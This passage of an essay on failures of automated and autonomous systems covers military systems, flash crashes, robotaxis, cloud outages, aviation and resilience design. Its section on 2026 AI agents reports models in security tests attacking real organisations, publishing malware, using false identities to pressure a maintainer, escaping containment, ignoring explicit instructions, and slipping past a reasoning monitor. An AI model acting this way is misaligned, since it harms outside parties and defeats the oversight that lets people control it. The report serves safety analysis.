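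An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that an error during a long autonomous flight could make a drone a threat to civilians or to its own side. He expected drones to still need operators in the short and medium term. *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) also reports that people still choose most targets. Probably only a small share of drones are autonomous, but nobody has a reliable count.

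### How often these failures happen

Even when the number of accidents is known, the failure rate depends on the denominator. The three friendly-fire incidents made up 25 per cent of the Patriot's 12 engagements in 2003. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate runs from about 5 to 57 per cent, and the true uncertainty is larger because the batteries shared software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, and Patriots shot down about one aircraft per 20,000 sorties. The rate per engagement matters to a commander deciding whether to let the system fire, while a pilot would be more interested in the risk per flight.

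For newer systems, the numbers of failures and uses are usually unknown. Bumblebee drones had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025, according to the manufacturer's documents. If none of those flights had ended in a serious error, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 0.3 per cent. But the manufacturer's figure doesn't include the number of errors, and neither army has much reason to publish its mistakes.

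The incident with the Chinese ship became public only because four people talked to reporters. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reports that more than 1.3 million US military personnel had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and sent it tens of millions of prompts in five months. Dividing the one known near miss by those prompts would give a tiny but unreliable rate, because there may have been other near misses, most prompts probably had nothing to do with choosing targets, and the analyst may have used a different chatbot.

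More incidents would not necessarily mean the technology had become more dangerous. If an army uses a system ten times as often and halves its error rate, the system will still make five times as many errors. Journalists may also report a larger share of incidents as they become more interested in AI. To find out whether autonomy increases the risk, researchers would need to know how often comparable systems with and without it complete the same tasks safely, but armies keep most of that information secret.

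The cases provide more evidence about whether failures are foreseeable. Before the Dhahran attack and the loss of the Tornado, somebody knew about the main fault in each case, and the *McCain*'s touch screens conflicted with the Pentagon's design standards. The ghost track, and perhaps the change of track number on the *Vincennes*, seem to have surprised everyone. These accidents may not be typical, because scholars study them partly for how well investigators documented them.

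These accidents are also a poor guide to how bad the worst failure could be. Each killed between one and 290 people, but a single false alarm in 1983 could have killed many millions if the Soviet Union had retaliated.

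## Evidence from markets, transport, computer networks and AI agents

Stock exchanges, transport regulators and technology companies publish much more about their failures than armies do. Some also record how often their machines worked properly, so researchers can calculate failure rates.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies fell about 900 points in less than five minutes, then regained most of the loss within the next 15. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate American share and futures markets, published the official explanation that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

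The crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the company's program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however little time had passed.

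The rule works only if high volume means there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. When they tried to sell their contracts, they mostly sold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The selling program responded to the extra volume by selling faster. For example, if investors trade 10,000 contracts in a minute, such a program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders pass another 10,000 back and forth in the same minute, it sells 1,800, although nobody new wants to buy.

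An automatic five-second pause on the futures exchange halted the fall in the E-mini, but by then the trouble had spread to shares. Many trading firms had set their programs to stop when prices moved unusually far, so that staff could investigate. This was prudent for each firm, but so many withdrew at once that some shares had almost no buyers. Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* notes that some securities traded at absurd prices. A few sold for a cent, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

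The crash did not require any component to break, which makes it a good example of a normal accident. According to the official report, the same company had sold 75,000 contracts earlier in the year, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that used price and time as well as volume. That sale took more than five hours, while the one on 6 May took 20 minutes. Traders were much more nervous on 6 May, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of human direction, but a person watching the price would have had an obvious reason to slow down.

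Nanex, a market data company, disputes the official account. It found that the program made most of its sales after prices had reached their lowest point, and blamed delayed price data and a flood of orders that traders placed and cancelled. The official report also did not mention Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London. In 2015, American prosecutors charged him with placing deceptive orders that had contributed to the crash. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing orders he meant to cancel.

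The crash astonished most investors, but its lasting damage was small. The Dow ended the day about 3 per cent down.

### Thousands of smaller crashes

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, looked for similar events on a much smaller scale. They searched the prices of American shares between 2006 and 2011 for moves that met three conditions:

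- The price changed at least ten times in the same direction without once moving back.
- The total change was more than 0.8 per cent.
- The whole move took less than 1.5 seconds.

They found 18,520 of these events, which is at least 12 per trading day. Crashes and upward spikes were about equally common, and most prices recovered quickly. Shorter events were more common, with about ten times as many lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as lasting 900 to 1,000.

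Johnson and colleagues then tested whether the sizes of the events followed a power law, as larger price movements usually do. The fit was very good for events that lasted more than a second. As they included shorter events, it broke down at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes. The crash threshold is about the time a chess grandmaster needs to notice that a king is in checkmate. They concluded that at this time scale markets change from a mixed phase, in which people still influence prices, to an "all-machine phase", in which only algorithms do.

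The timing is suggestive, but the data did not identify who was trading. Excluding the short events also removes most of the sample, and a test is less likely to reject a power law when there are few events. Some of the apparent change could therefore come from sample size, although Johnson and colleagues say that other statistical measures showed it too.

#### The crowding model

Their explanation uses a simple model of N traders, human or machine, who all watch the last m price moves, recorded only as up or down. Each trader has a few strategies, which are rules for what to do after each possible sequence of moves. At every step, each trader uses whichever of its strategies has worked best recently, or stays out if none has worked well.

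The model has 2^(m+1) strategies that differ in important ways, and its behaviour depends on the ratio

η = 2^(m+1)/N.

If η is above 1, there are more strategies than traders, so few traders act alike at the same time and their orders largely cancel. The typical price fluctuation then grows roughly in proportion to the square root of N. If η is below 1, traders crowd into the same strategies without intending to, and fluctuations grow in proportion to N. The table gives the model's approximate standard deviations when each trader has two strategies.

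| | 100 traders | 1,000 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Traders remember 12 moves (8,192 strategies) | 10 | 30 |
| Traders remember 3 moves (16 strategies) | 14 to 20 | 144 to 204 |

With long memories, ten times as many traders make fluctuations three times as large. With short memories, they make them ten times as large.

A crash in the model is self-reinforcing. Suppose the price has just fallen three times in a row, and the strategies that have done best recently are those that sell after three falls. Their selling causes another fall, so the last three moves are again all down and the same strategies sell again. This continues until those strategies lose their good record. A similar cycle of buying after three rises can produce the rebound.

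The model's most interesting feature for the argument about autonomy is that the traders' errors become correlated because they have too few different ways to react, even though they neither communicate nor run identical software. Johnson and colleagues associate the crowded case with machines because very fast programs have to be simple. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and real trading programs use much more information than the last few price moves.

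The ten shares with the most events all belonged to financial institutions, which could suggest a link with the 2008 financial crisis. A simpler explanation is that bank shares were extremely volatile during the crisis, so they would have crossed the 0.8 per cent threshold more often anyway.

#### Order rules and single traders

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, used the same definition but examined how the trades were carried out. They studied 5,140 events from four especially volatile months. In 67.85 per cent of them, the trades were intermarket sweep orders, a type of order that trades immediately on one chosen exchange. Another 4.64 per cent resulted from exchanges automatically passing orders to one another, and the remaining 27.51 per cent fitted neither category.

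Sweep orders can cause a crash because American rules protect only the best price on each exchange. Suppose someone wants to sell 5,000 shares. Exchanges A and B each have buyers for 500 shares at $10.00. B also has buyers for 6,000 at $9.99, but the remaining buyers on A offer much less. The seller must sell to the buyers at $10.00 on both exchanges, but may then send the other 4,000 shares to A and drive the price there down to $9.50, even though buyers on B are still offering $9.99. The next ordinary trade brings the price back up.

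This differs sharply from the crowding model, because one trader in a hurry can cause the whole event. It also answers an argument by Johnson and colleagues, who thought regulation was unlikely to be responsible because spikes were as common as crashes. That would rule out a regulation that applies only to falling prices, but the sweep-order rule works the same way in both directions.

Golub and colleagues still suspect high-frequency traders, because ordinary investors cannot send sweep orders and the events are so fast, but they describe this as speculation. They also found that the gap between the best buying and selling prices more than doubled, from 0.24 to 0.58 per cent, and stayed wide for at least a minute. Even an event that lasts less than half a second therefore makes trading more expensive for others.

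#### Do fast traders make extreme moves worse?

In *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (2018), Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues found little evidence that high-frequency traders cause extreme price moves. On average, these traders reduce such moves by buying when slower traders rush to sell and selling when they rush to buy. But this holds only when a single share is moving. When several shares make extreme moves at the same time, high-frequency traders take more liquidity (the supply of willing buyers and sellers) than they provide.

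Evidence about the shortest events is less clear. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019), in *High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events*, studied 74 Nasdaq shares and described as ambiguous the behaviour of fast traders around 1.5-second crashes. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, found that liquidity is the main factor in producing such events and that the pattern is similar from year to year.

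Brogaard's result matters most for the argument about autonomy because it shows a risk that a regulator would miss by examining one share at a time. Fast traders usually make the market safer, but their help is least dependable when many shares are in trouble together, which is when the market most needs it.

#### Are these events Black Swans?

Johnson and colleagues say that they use "black swan" for convenience. The events they describe happen a dozen times a day, so they are not unexpected, and most are not important. For most investors, they were trivial unknown unknowns until Nanex drew attention to them in 2010.

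A small event for the market can still be a disaster for one company. On 23 March 2012, the exchange operator BATS sold its own shares to the public for the first time. They started trading at $15.25 and fell to a fraction of a cent within 1.5 seconds, and the company withdrew them from trading the same day. The crash may have been a Black Swan for BATS, but it does not justify applying the label to all 18,520 events in Johnson's data, which end in 2011, before the BATS crash.

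### Driverless cars

Driverless cars provide some of the best evidence on average risk. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, the company's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Their rate of crashes that seriously injured or killed someone was 95 per cent lower.

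The second figure is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even with so few crashes, a standard confidence interval implies a reduction of roughly 85 per cent or more. The human figures come from police records for the same cities and types of road, and Waymo adjusts them for the districts where its cars drive most. It also corrects them for injuries that people do not report to the police, but not for unreported serious injuries.

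Waymo has an interest in these results, but other data support them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 88 per cent lower than for human drivers, and injury claims were 92 per cent lower. Waymo's advantage over recent cars with driver-assistance features was almost as large. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the types of crash reported by all driverless-car companies, also points to especially large reductions at junctions.

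These averages are incomplete evidence of safety. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Deaths are also too rare for a reliable comparison with human drivers. At the American average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. A fault that could make every car fail on the same day would not affect the crash rate until the failure happened.

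#### The San Francisco power cut

A milder failure of this kind occurred on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. Waymo's cars stalled at dark junctions and in traffic lanes, and the company suspended its service. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports more than 1,500 stalled cars, though this figure may include some cars more than once, because press reports put the local fleet in the hundreds. People had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases.

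Waymo's cars were programmed to treat traffic lights without power as four-way stops. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports the company's statement that its cars successfully passed 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a request for a remote employee to confirm that its choice is safe, and Smart Cities Dive reports that the power cut produced more of these requests than Waymo could answer.

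A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose a support centre can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receives five from cars. If a power cut raises that to 60, the queue grows by 40 a minute. After half an hour, 1,200 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait an hour. Tests with a few cars at one dark junction would not reveal this problem.

Waymo's cars failed together because they all depended on the same small group of people, so the failure does not fit the simple argument that autonomy is dangerous because it removes people. Part of Waymo's solution was to give the cars more information about regional power cuts, which should let them decide more for themselves. This would shorten the queue, but it would also remove some human checks on cars that all run the same software.

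The harm was mainly blocked traffic, and a power cut in a large city is foreseeable. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that hundreds of frozen cars would be much more dangerous during an earthquake, flood or fire. An earthquake is expected in San Francisco, so the city and the company could not reasonably call that scenario a Black Swan either.

Self-driving cars can thus be much safer than human drivers on average but more prone to failing all at once, like the new fleet in the earlier example. For now, the benefit is far larger than the known harm. Waymo calculates that its cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

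### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Computer networks can fail in the same way without any advanced AI. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, a fault at AWS in northern Virginia began to disrupt thousands of websites and apps, including Snapchat, Signal and those of several British banks.

Amazon's published account traces the fault to the system that maintains internet addresses for DynamoDB, one of its databases. One program regularly wrote new lists of addresses, called plans, and three copies of a second program applied them. Amazon ran three copies so that the system would keep working if one failed.

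1. One copy became unusually slow while it was applying an old plan.
2. Another copy applied a newer plan and started deleting plans that were far out of date.
3. The slow copy then overwrote the newer plan with the old one. It had checked earlier that its plan was up to date, but that was no longer true.
4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use. The database's address list was left empty, and the system could not repair it automatically.

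Every step ran as instructed, but the result depended on which process finished first, which programmers call a race condition. The backup copies were meant to prevent outages, but this conflict could not have occurred with a single copy.

Engineers restored the addresses in less than three hours, but other systems had depended on the database. One of these, which manages the physical servers that customers rent, had lost contact with many of those servers. When the database returned, the system tried to reconnect to so many servers at once that its attempts expired before finishing, and it started them again. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Engineers slowed the incoming work and restarted some of the machines. Later, automatic health checks began to remove equipment that was working properly, so the engineers switched off the automatic removal. Customers could not start new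 servers normally until the following afternoon.

The outage supports two claims in the argument about autonomy: that automated processes can interact in ways their designers did not foresee, and that people can limit the damage by improvising and switching automation off. But the programs involved were simple and had little autonomy in Ilachinski's sense. Giving them less freedom would not have helped, since they already did only what their instructions specified.

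The particular sequence of events surprised Amazon. Customers such as banks could not have foreseen the cause either, but they could have foreseen a long interruption, because the same region had suffered major outages in 2017, 2020 and 2021.

### Commercial aviation

Flying is the strongest counterexample to the idea that more automation leads to more disasters. Long-distance airliners of the 1950s often carried a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots. Today two pilots fly with the help of computers, and autopilots control the aircraft for most of a typical flight. On many aircraft, software prevents pilots from making some dangerous manoeuvres.

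Over the same period, flying became much safer. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death fell by a factor of about 39, from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

Flying also became safer because engines became more reliable, weather forecasts improved, airlines trained crews to question a captain's mistakes, and investigators studied each accident and shared what they learned. It is therefore hard to say how much automation contributed, but anyone who claims that it inevitably makes complex systems more dangerous has to explain why the risk fell so far.

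One explanation is that airlines automated the control of aircraft but still rely on people for coordination. Pilots can take over, controllers on the ground keep aircraft apart, and mechanics report faults that may affect other aircraft of the same type. The harm from an accident is also limited, because most accidents involve one aircraft and don't make other flights less safe.

Relying on a human to take over from an automated system sometimes fails. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The confused pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. A human backup is less useful if the machine hands over control only in rare and difficult situations.

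The Boeing 737 MAX is a better example of a fault shared by a fleet. Boeing had added software that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor, and pilots' manuals did not describe it. Faulty sensor readings led to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people. The second crash was not a Black Swan for the US Federal Aviation Administration. After the first, the agency had estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem, and it had allowed the aircraft to keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

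In another case, the industry reacted in time. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 suddenly lost height. No one died, but more than a dozen people needed hospital treatment. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer, a common-mode fault that left about 6,000 aircraft potentially vulnerable, more than half of the world's A320 family. Airlines corrected most of them within a few days, usually by returning to an earlier version of the software.

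Aviation's record therefore supports the idea that automation can greatly reduce average risk. It is weaker evidence about systems that change faster and lack aviation's independent investigators and physical limits on damage.

### AI agents that left their tests in 2026

AI agents now work with far less supervision than an autopilot receives. In 2026, several developers and testers found that agents had acted against real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests.

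Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in September. The company tests new models by asking them to break into imaginary computer systems. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work without further human instructions.

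The incidents caused real harm. In the one that worried Anthropic most, a model called Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and it also entered a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target, copying users' data and deleting records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it inferred that they were real. Anthropic has notified the affected parties.

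The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident in July. It had deliberately given the agents internet access to measure what they could do. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because somebody was vigilant.

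UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) examined why the model had behaved this way. In the technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation and gradually added evidence that the target was a real person. As the evidence grew, the model more often answered, when asked directly, that an attack would cause harm. It kept attacking anyway, even after 16 additions of evidence. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 trials. Five of the six other models compared also often attacked in situations where they had answered that this would harm real people.

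A tester who only asked the models questions would have been reassured, which supports the claim that testing can miss behaviour that appears during long, difficult tasks. Anthropic also reports that its checks before release had never included an exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

The incidents also show how a safeguard can fail together with the system it is meant to check. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the reasoning's repeated descriptions of the targets as simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, would have caught the incident.

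#### Why these are warnings and not Black Swans

The incidents caused real but limited harm, so they do not meet Taleb's condition of extreme impact. They were also only partly unexpected. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same reckless behaviour and biased reasoning in earlier models, and regards the incidents as more severe cases of known problems. Giving an agent internet access and switching off safeguards is obviously dangerous, even if UK AISI had not expected behaviour this severe.

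The failures also had different causes. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, pointed out in Scientific American that Anthropic's and Meta's models had reached the internet by accident, OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, and UK AISI had allowed access on purpose. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said. Once UK AISI noticed unusual traffic, it took about an hour to contain the incident, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier.

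These numbers do not give a general failure rate. Ten runs out of 122 is about 8 per cent, but 9 of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5. The runs were not statistically independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Normal safeguards were also off. Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts found only the four incidents it already knew about, which would imply a far lower rate, but a similar failure was unlikely or impossible in most of those transcripts.

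Newer models do better in some respects. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Both newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic cannot be sure how they would behave against real targets.

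## Managing systems whose worst failures cannot be foreseen

Nobody can plan specifically for a failure that nobody has imagined. Taleb therefore advises people to put less effort into forecasting and more into limiting the harm a failure could do to them. A factory owner who doesn't know whether a flood, a software error or an attack will cut off the electricity can still buy a generator.

### Taleb's advice in practice

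**Redundancy** means keeping more than a system needs on a normal day. After the 2011 earthquake disrupted its supplies, Toyota had its suppliers hold enough computer chips to last two to six months. The stocks looked wasteful until early 2021, when a chip shortage halted production at several rival carmakers while Toyota's factories kept running. Toyota did not need to foresee the pandemic that led to the shortage. But the shortage outlasted the stocks, and Toyota cut its planned production for September 2021 by about 40 per cent.

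Dividing a system into **small units** limits how much one failure can destroy. International rules restrict the size of each cargo tank in an oil tanker, so that a hole in the hull releases only part of the oil. If harm grows with the square of the amount spilled, ten separate spills of 10,000 tonnes cause a tenth as much harm as one spill of 100,000 tonnes.

Avoiding ruin matters more to Taleb than a good average result. Suppose a bet triples the stake nine times out of ten and loses it otherwise. The average return is 2.7 times the stake, but an investor who stakes all their money each time has only a 12 per cent chance of surviving 20 bets. An investor who stakes a tenth of their money each time gains 20 per cent or loses 10 per cent, and always has something left. Taleb's "barbell" strategy also limits the amount at risk, by putting 85 to 90 per cent of an investor's money in extremely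 safe assets and the rest in highly speculative ones.

Removing sources of fragility often means reducing debt. A bank with £100 of assets and £97 of debt becomes insolvent if its assets lose just over 3 per cent of their value. If it owes £85, it can survive a fall of almost 15 per cent, whatever causes the loss.

**Antifragility** requires a system to gain from small shocks. The streaming company Netflix uses a program called Chaos Monkey to switch off its own servers at random during working hours, when engineers are present to respond. Netflix later rehearsed the loss of an entire Amazon cloud region. In September 2015, many websites were disrupted by a failure of DynamoDB, the Amazon database that also failed in 2025. Netflix, by its own account, had only a brief interruption, which it credited to its rehearsals, but nobody knows how it would have fared without them.

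### Engineering limits on damage

Engineers have more specific measures, and each reduces a different part of the risk.

| Measure | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, time and ammunition | The damage one machine can do | The chance of failure, and many machines failing together |
| Diverse software | The number of machines that share a fault | Mistakes that all the programs have in common |
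| Decoupling | The spread of a failure | The first failure |
| Circuit breakers | The speed of a failure | Causes that persist after the pause |
| Staged release | The number of machines exposed to a new fault | Faults that take a long time to appear |
| Fault tolerance | The chance that one broken part stops the system | Common-mode failures |

Limits on area, time and ammunition work even if nobody understands the fault. A drone with two missiles can make at most two wrong strikes. The limit should not depend on the software that might fail, so a small fuel tank is more dependable than software that lands the drone after 20 minutes.

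Diverse software would help the fleet of 1,000 identical machines that all err together in 1 mission out of 10,000. Suppose the owner divides them among four programs, each with a fault that appears as often as the original but independently of the others. A group of 250 machines then fails in about 4 missions out of 10,000. The average number of errors stays the same, but if harm grows with the square of simultaneous errors, average harm falls from 100 units per mission to about 25. The owner also sees failures four times as often and can learn from them sooner. The benefit shrinks if the programs make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's did.

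Decoupling a system from its neighbours protects it from their failures but makes it harder for them to help. During the blackout of August 2003, Quebec largely escaped because its grid connects to its neighbours through direct-current links, which do not pass on disturbances in the way ordinary lines do. Texas also has few links to other grids, so when a winter storm shut down many of its power stations in February 2021, it could import little electricity. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

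Staged release might have prevented most of the damage on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. If it had first sent the update to 1 per cent of those computers and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. Such a trial is much less useful for finding rare faults. If a fault crashes one computer in 10,000 each day, a one-day trial on 1,000 computers has only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it.

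Fault tolerance usually relies on spare parts that can take over. Suppose three flight computers vote on every command, and each independently gives a wrong answer on 1 flight in 1,000. At least two will be wrong on about 3 flights in a million. If a shared fault also makes all three wrong on 1 flight in 100,000, the total rises to about 13 in a million. Adding two more identical computers would prevent almost all of the 3 failures caused by independent errors but none of the 10 caused by the shared fault.

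### When a backup adds risk

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in "The Problem of Redundancy Problem" (2004) that extra safeguards can make a system less safe. A backup can introduce a new way to fail. People may also neglect a check because they assume somebody else will do it, or take more risks because they feel protected.

The Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit is an example of the first problem. Its designers had added metal plates as a late safety measure. In 1966, one came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

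The right number of backups depends on the risk each one adds. Suppose a plant has one emergency a year, and each backup pump has a 10 per cent chance of failing to start. Each pump also has a 0.2 per cent chance per year of causing an accident itself, such as by catching fire. If all these failures are independent, the yearly accident risk is about 10.2 per cent with one pump, 1.4 per cent with two and 0.7 per cent with three, but it rises to 0.8 per cent with four.

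Sagan's objection is strongest against backups that interact closely with the system they protect. An additional program that can override a pilot needs much more scrutiny than Toyota's chips, which sat in a warehouse and could hardly cause an accident. Taleb recommends simplicity as well as redundancy, and the two are easiest to combine when the backup is separate and does very little.

### What market circuit breakers have shown

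American exchanges pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. At 20 per cent they close for the day. Trading stopped at the 7 per cent threshold four times in March 2020. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the pauses had worked as intended, and found no significant sign that traders had rushed to sell as the threshold approached. The pauses did not stop the decline, however, and on 16 March the index closed 12 per cent lower.

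In January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Prices reached both limits on the first trading day. On 7 January, the market closed within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the scheme that evening. The two thresholds were so close that investors had good reason to sell immediately after the first pause, before the market closed for the day. "The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers", by Hui Chen and colleagues, shows with a mathematical model that this "magnet effect" can make a market more volatile and more likely to reach its limit. China's shares were already falling, so the model does not establish how much of the crash the rule caused.

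Pauses for individual securities can also interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 such pauses. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, partly because dealers could not calculate that value while trading in some of those shares was paused.

A circuit breaker for other machines would need a safe way to stop them. A share that nobody is trading does no harm, but a driverless car that stops in a traffic lane may block an ambulance, and an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land.

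### People as the safeguard

Many safety plans rely on a person to take over when automation fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) why this is harder than it seems. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts they could not automate, including emergencies.

Operators lose skills they rarely use. Even motivated people cannot watch closely for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. If a computer makes better or faster decisions than its operator, the operator has no easy way to check them. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, whose operators get little practice, may need the greatest investment in training.

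People also tend to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny, which psychologists call automation bias. In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students perform a simulated flying task. Those with an automated aid missed 41 per cent of the events that the aid failed to report, while those without one missed only 3 per cent of them.

Experts make the same error. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, doctors with 20 hours of training in AI used a chatbot to help diagnose written cases. Accuracy was about 85 per cent among those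 who saw only correct suggestions and 73 per cent among those who saw some deliberate errors.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, people with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. A short training course could therefore make operators trust the machine more without making them much better at catching its errors.

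Second-guessing a machine also introduces errors. The most experienced radiologists departed from about 18 per cent of the correct suggestions. If they did the same with software that was right in 95 cases out of 100, they would correct about two of its five errors but overrule about 17 of its 95 correct answers. These figures are only illustrative, because they might behave differently if they knew how reliable the software was.

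### Human–machine teams

Scharre argues that we don't have to choose between people and machines and can combine them in teams he calls "centaurs", in which machines supply speed and precision while people supply context, moral judgement and the ability to stop. In a well-known example, two amateurs using three ordinary computers won a 2005 chess tournament, beating grandmasters who also had computer help. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. Scharre accepts that teams don't work when decisions must be faster than human reactions or when the machine loses contact with its operator.

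Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better.

These averages do not show whether people can prevent the worst failures. A supervisor who makes ordinary decisions slightly worse could still be valuable by stopping a fault that affects an entire fleet. This suggests that supervisors should watch for unusual patterns across the fleet and halt it if necessary, rather than review every decision. They also need information independent of the machine, which Petrov had and the Patriot crew lacked.

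### Should AI safety become antifragile?

Jin and Lee want AI developers to build systems that improve under stress, as Netflix's did. They propose exposing AI systems to controlled versions of rare events, both before and during deployment, and monitoring continuously for new kinds of attack. They object that developers currently test a system once against a fixed set of problems, while its surroundings and attackers keep changing.

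They also calculate a minimum for the robustness gap. If an agent overrates its chosen policy by at least c, misjudges the truly best policy by no more than ε, and rates its own policy above the best one by no more than δ, the gap is at least c − δ − ε. In the earlier example, the agent overrated its policy by 80. If it also valued the best policy at 95 instead of 90, ε and δ would both be 5, so the gap would be at least 70. Further training on familiar cases will not close the gap if the agent still assumes the disaster that makes its policy so bad is impossible.

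Sceptics could reply that developers already update their models frequently, but Jin and Lee answer that updates usually repair known faults, and that new faults may appear faster than developers can fix them. They respond to the objection that safety requires caution, not experiments, by proposing that failures occur in simulations or on a small scale, where people can recover from them, with ordinary safeguards still in place.

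This is sensible advice, but it is hard to ensure that failures will be recoverable. In 2026, some of the worst known behaviour by AI agents happened during tests that were supposed to be safe, and it caused damage outside them. Developers need dependable isolation and monitoring before they deliberately make a test harder. They may also learn little from a simulation if the model can recognise it as one. As in Wentworth's example of the insurer, learning from small failures helps with large ones only if they share a cause.

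Researchers could better test whether a model has become antifragile by holding back some kinds of failure entirely and measuring whether practice on the others made the model safer when it encountered the kinds held back. Improvement on the problems in its stress tests would not show antifragility. Jin and Lee acknowledge that existing methods achieve only part of what they want. These methods include hiring people to attack a model and training it on what those people find.

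Learning from shocks also requires surviving them. Taleb observes that each plane crash makes later flights safer, but aviation can learn this way only because one crash leaves almost all other aircraft untouched. Suppose a society faces one shock a year, and the first has a 2 per cent chance of destroying it. If the society learns enough from each shock it survives to cut the next one's chance of destroying it by a tenth, its chance of eventual destruction is about 18 per cent. Without learning, destruction would be certain in the long run. But the danger is greatest at the beginning, when the society has learned least, so it needs other protection first.

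### Testing and review under Directive 3000.09

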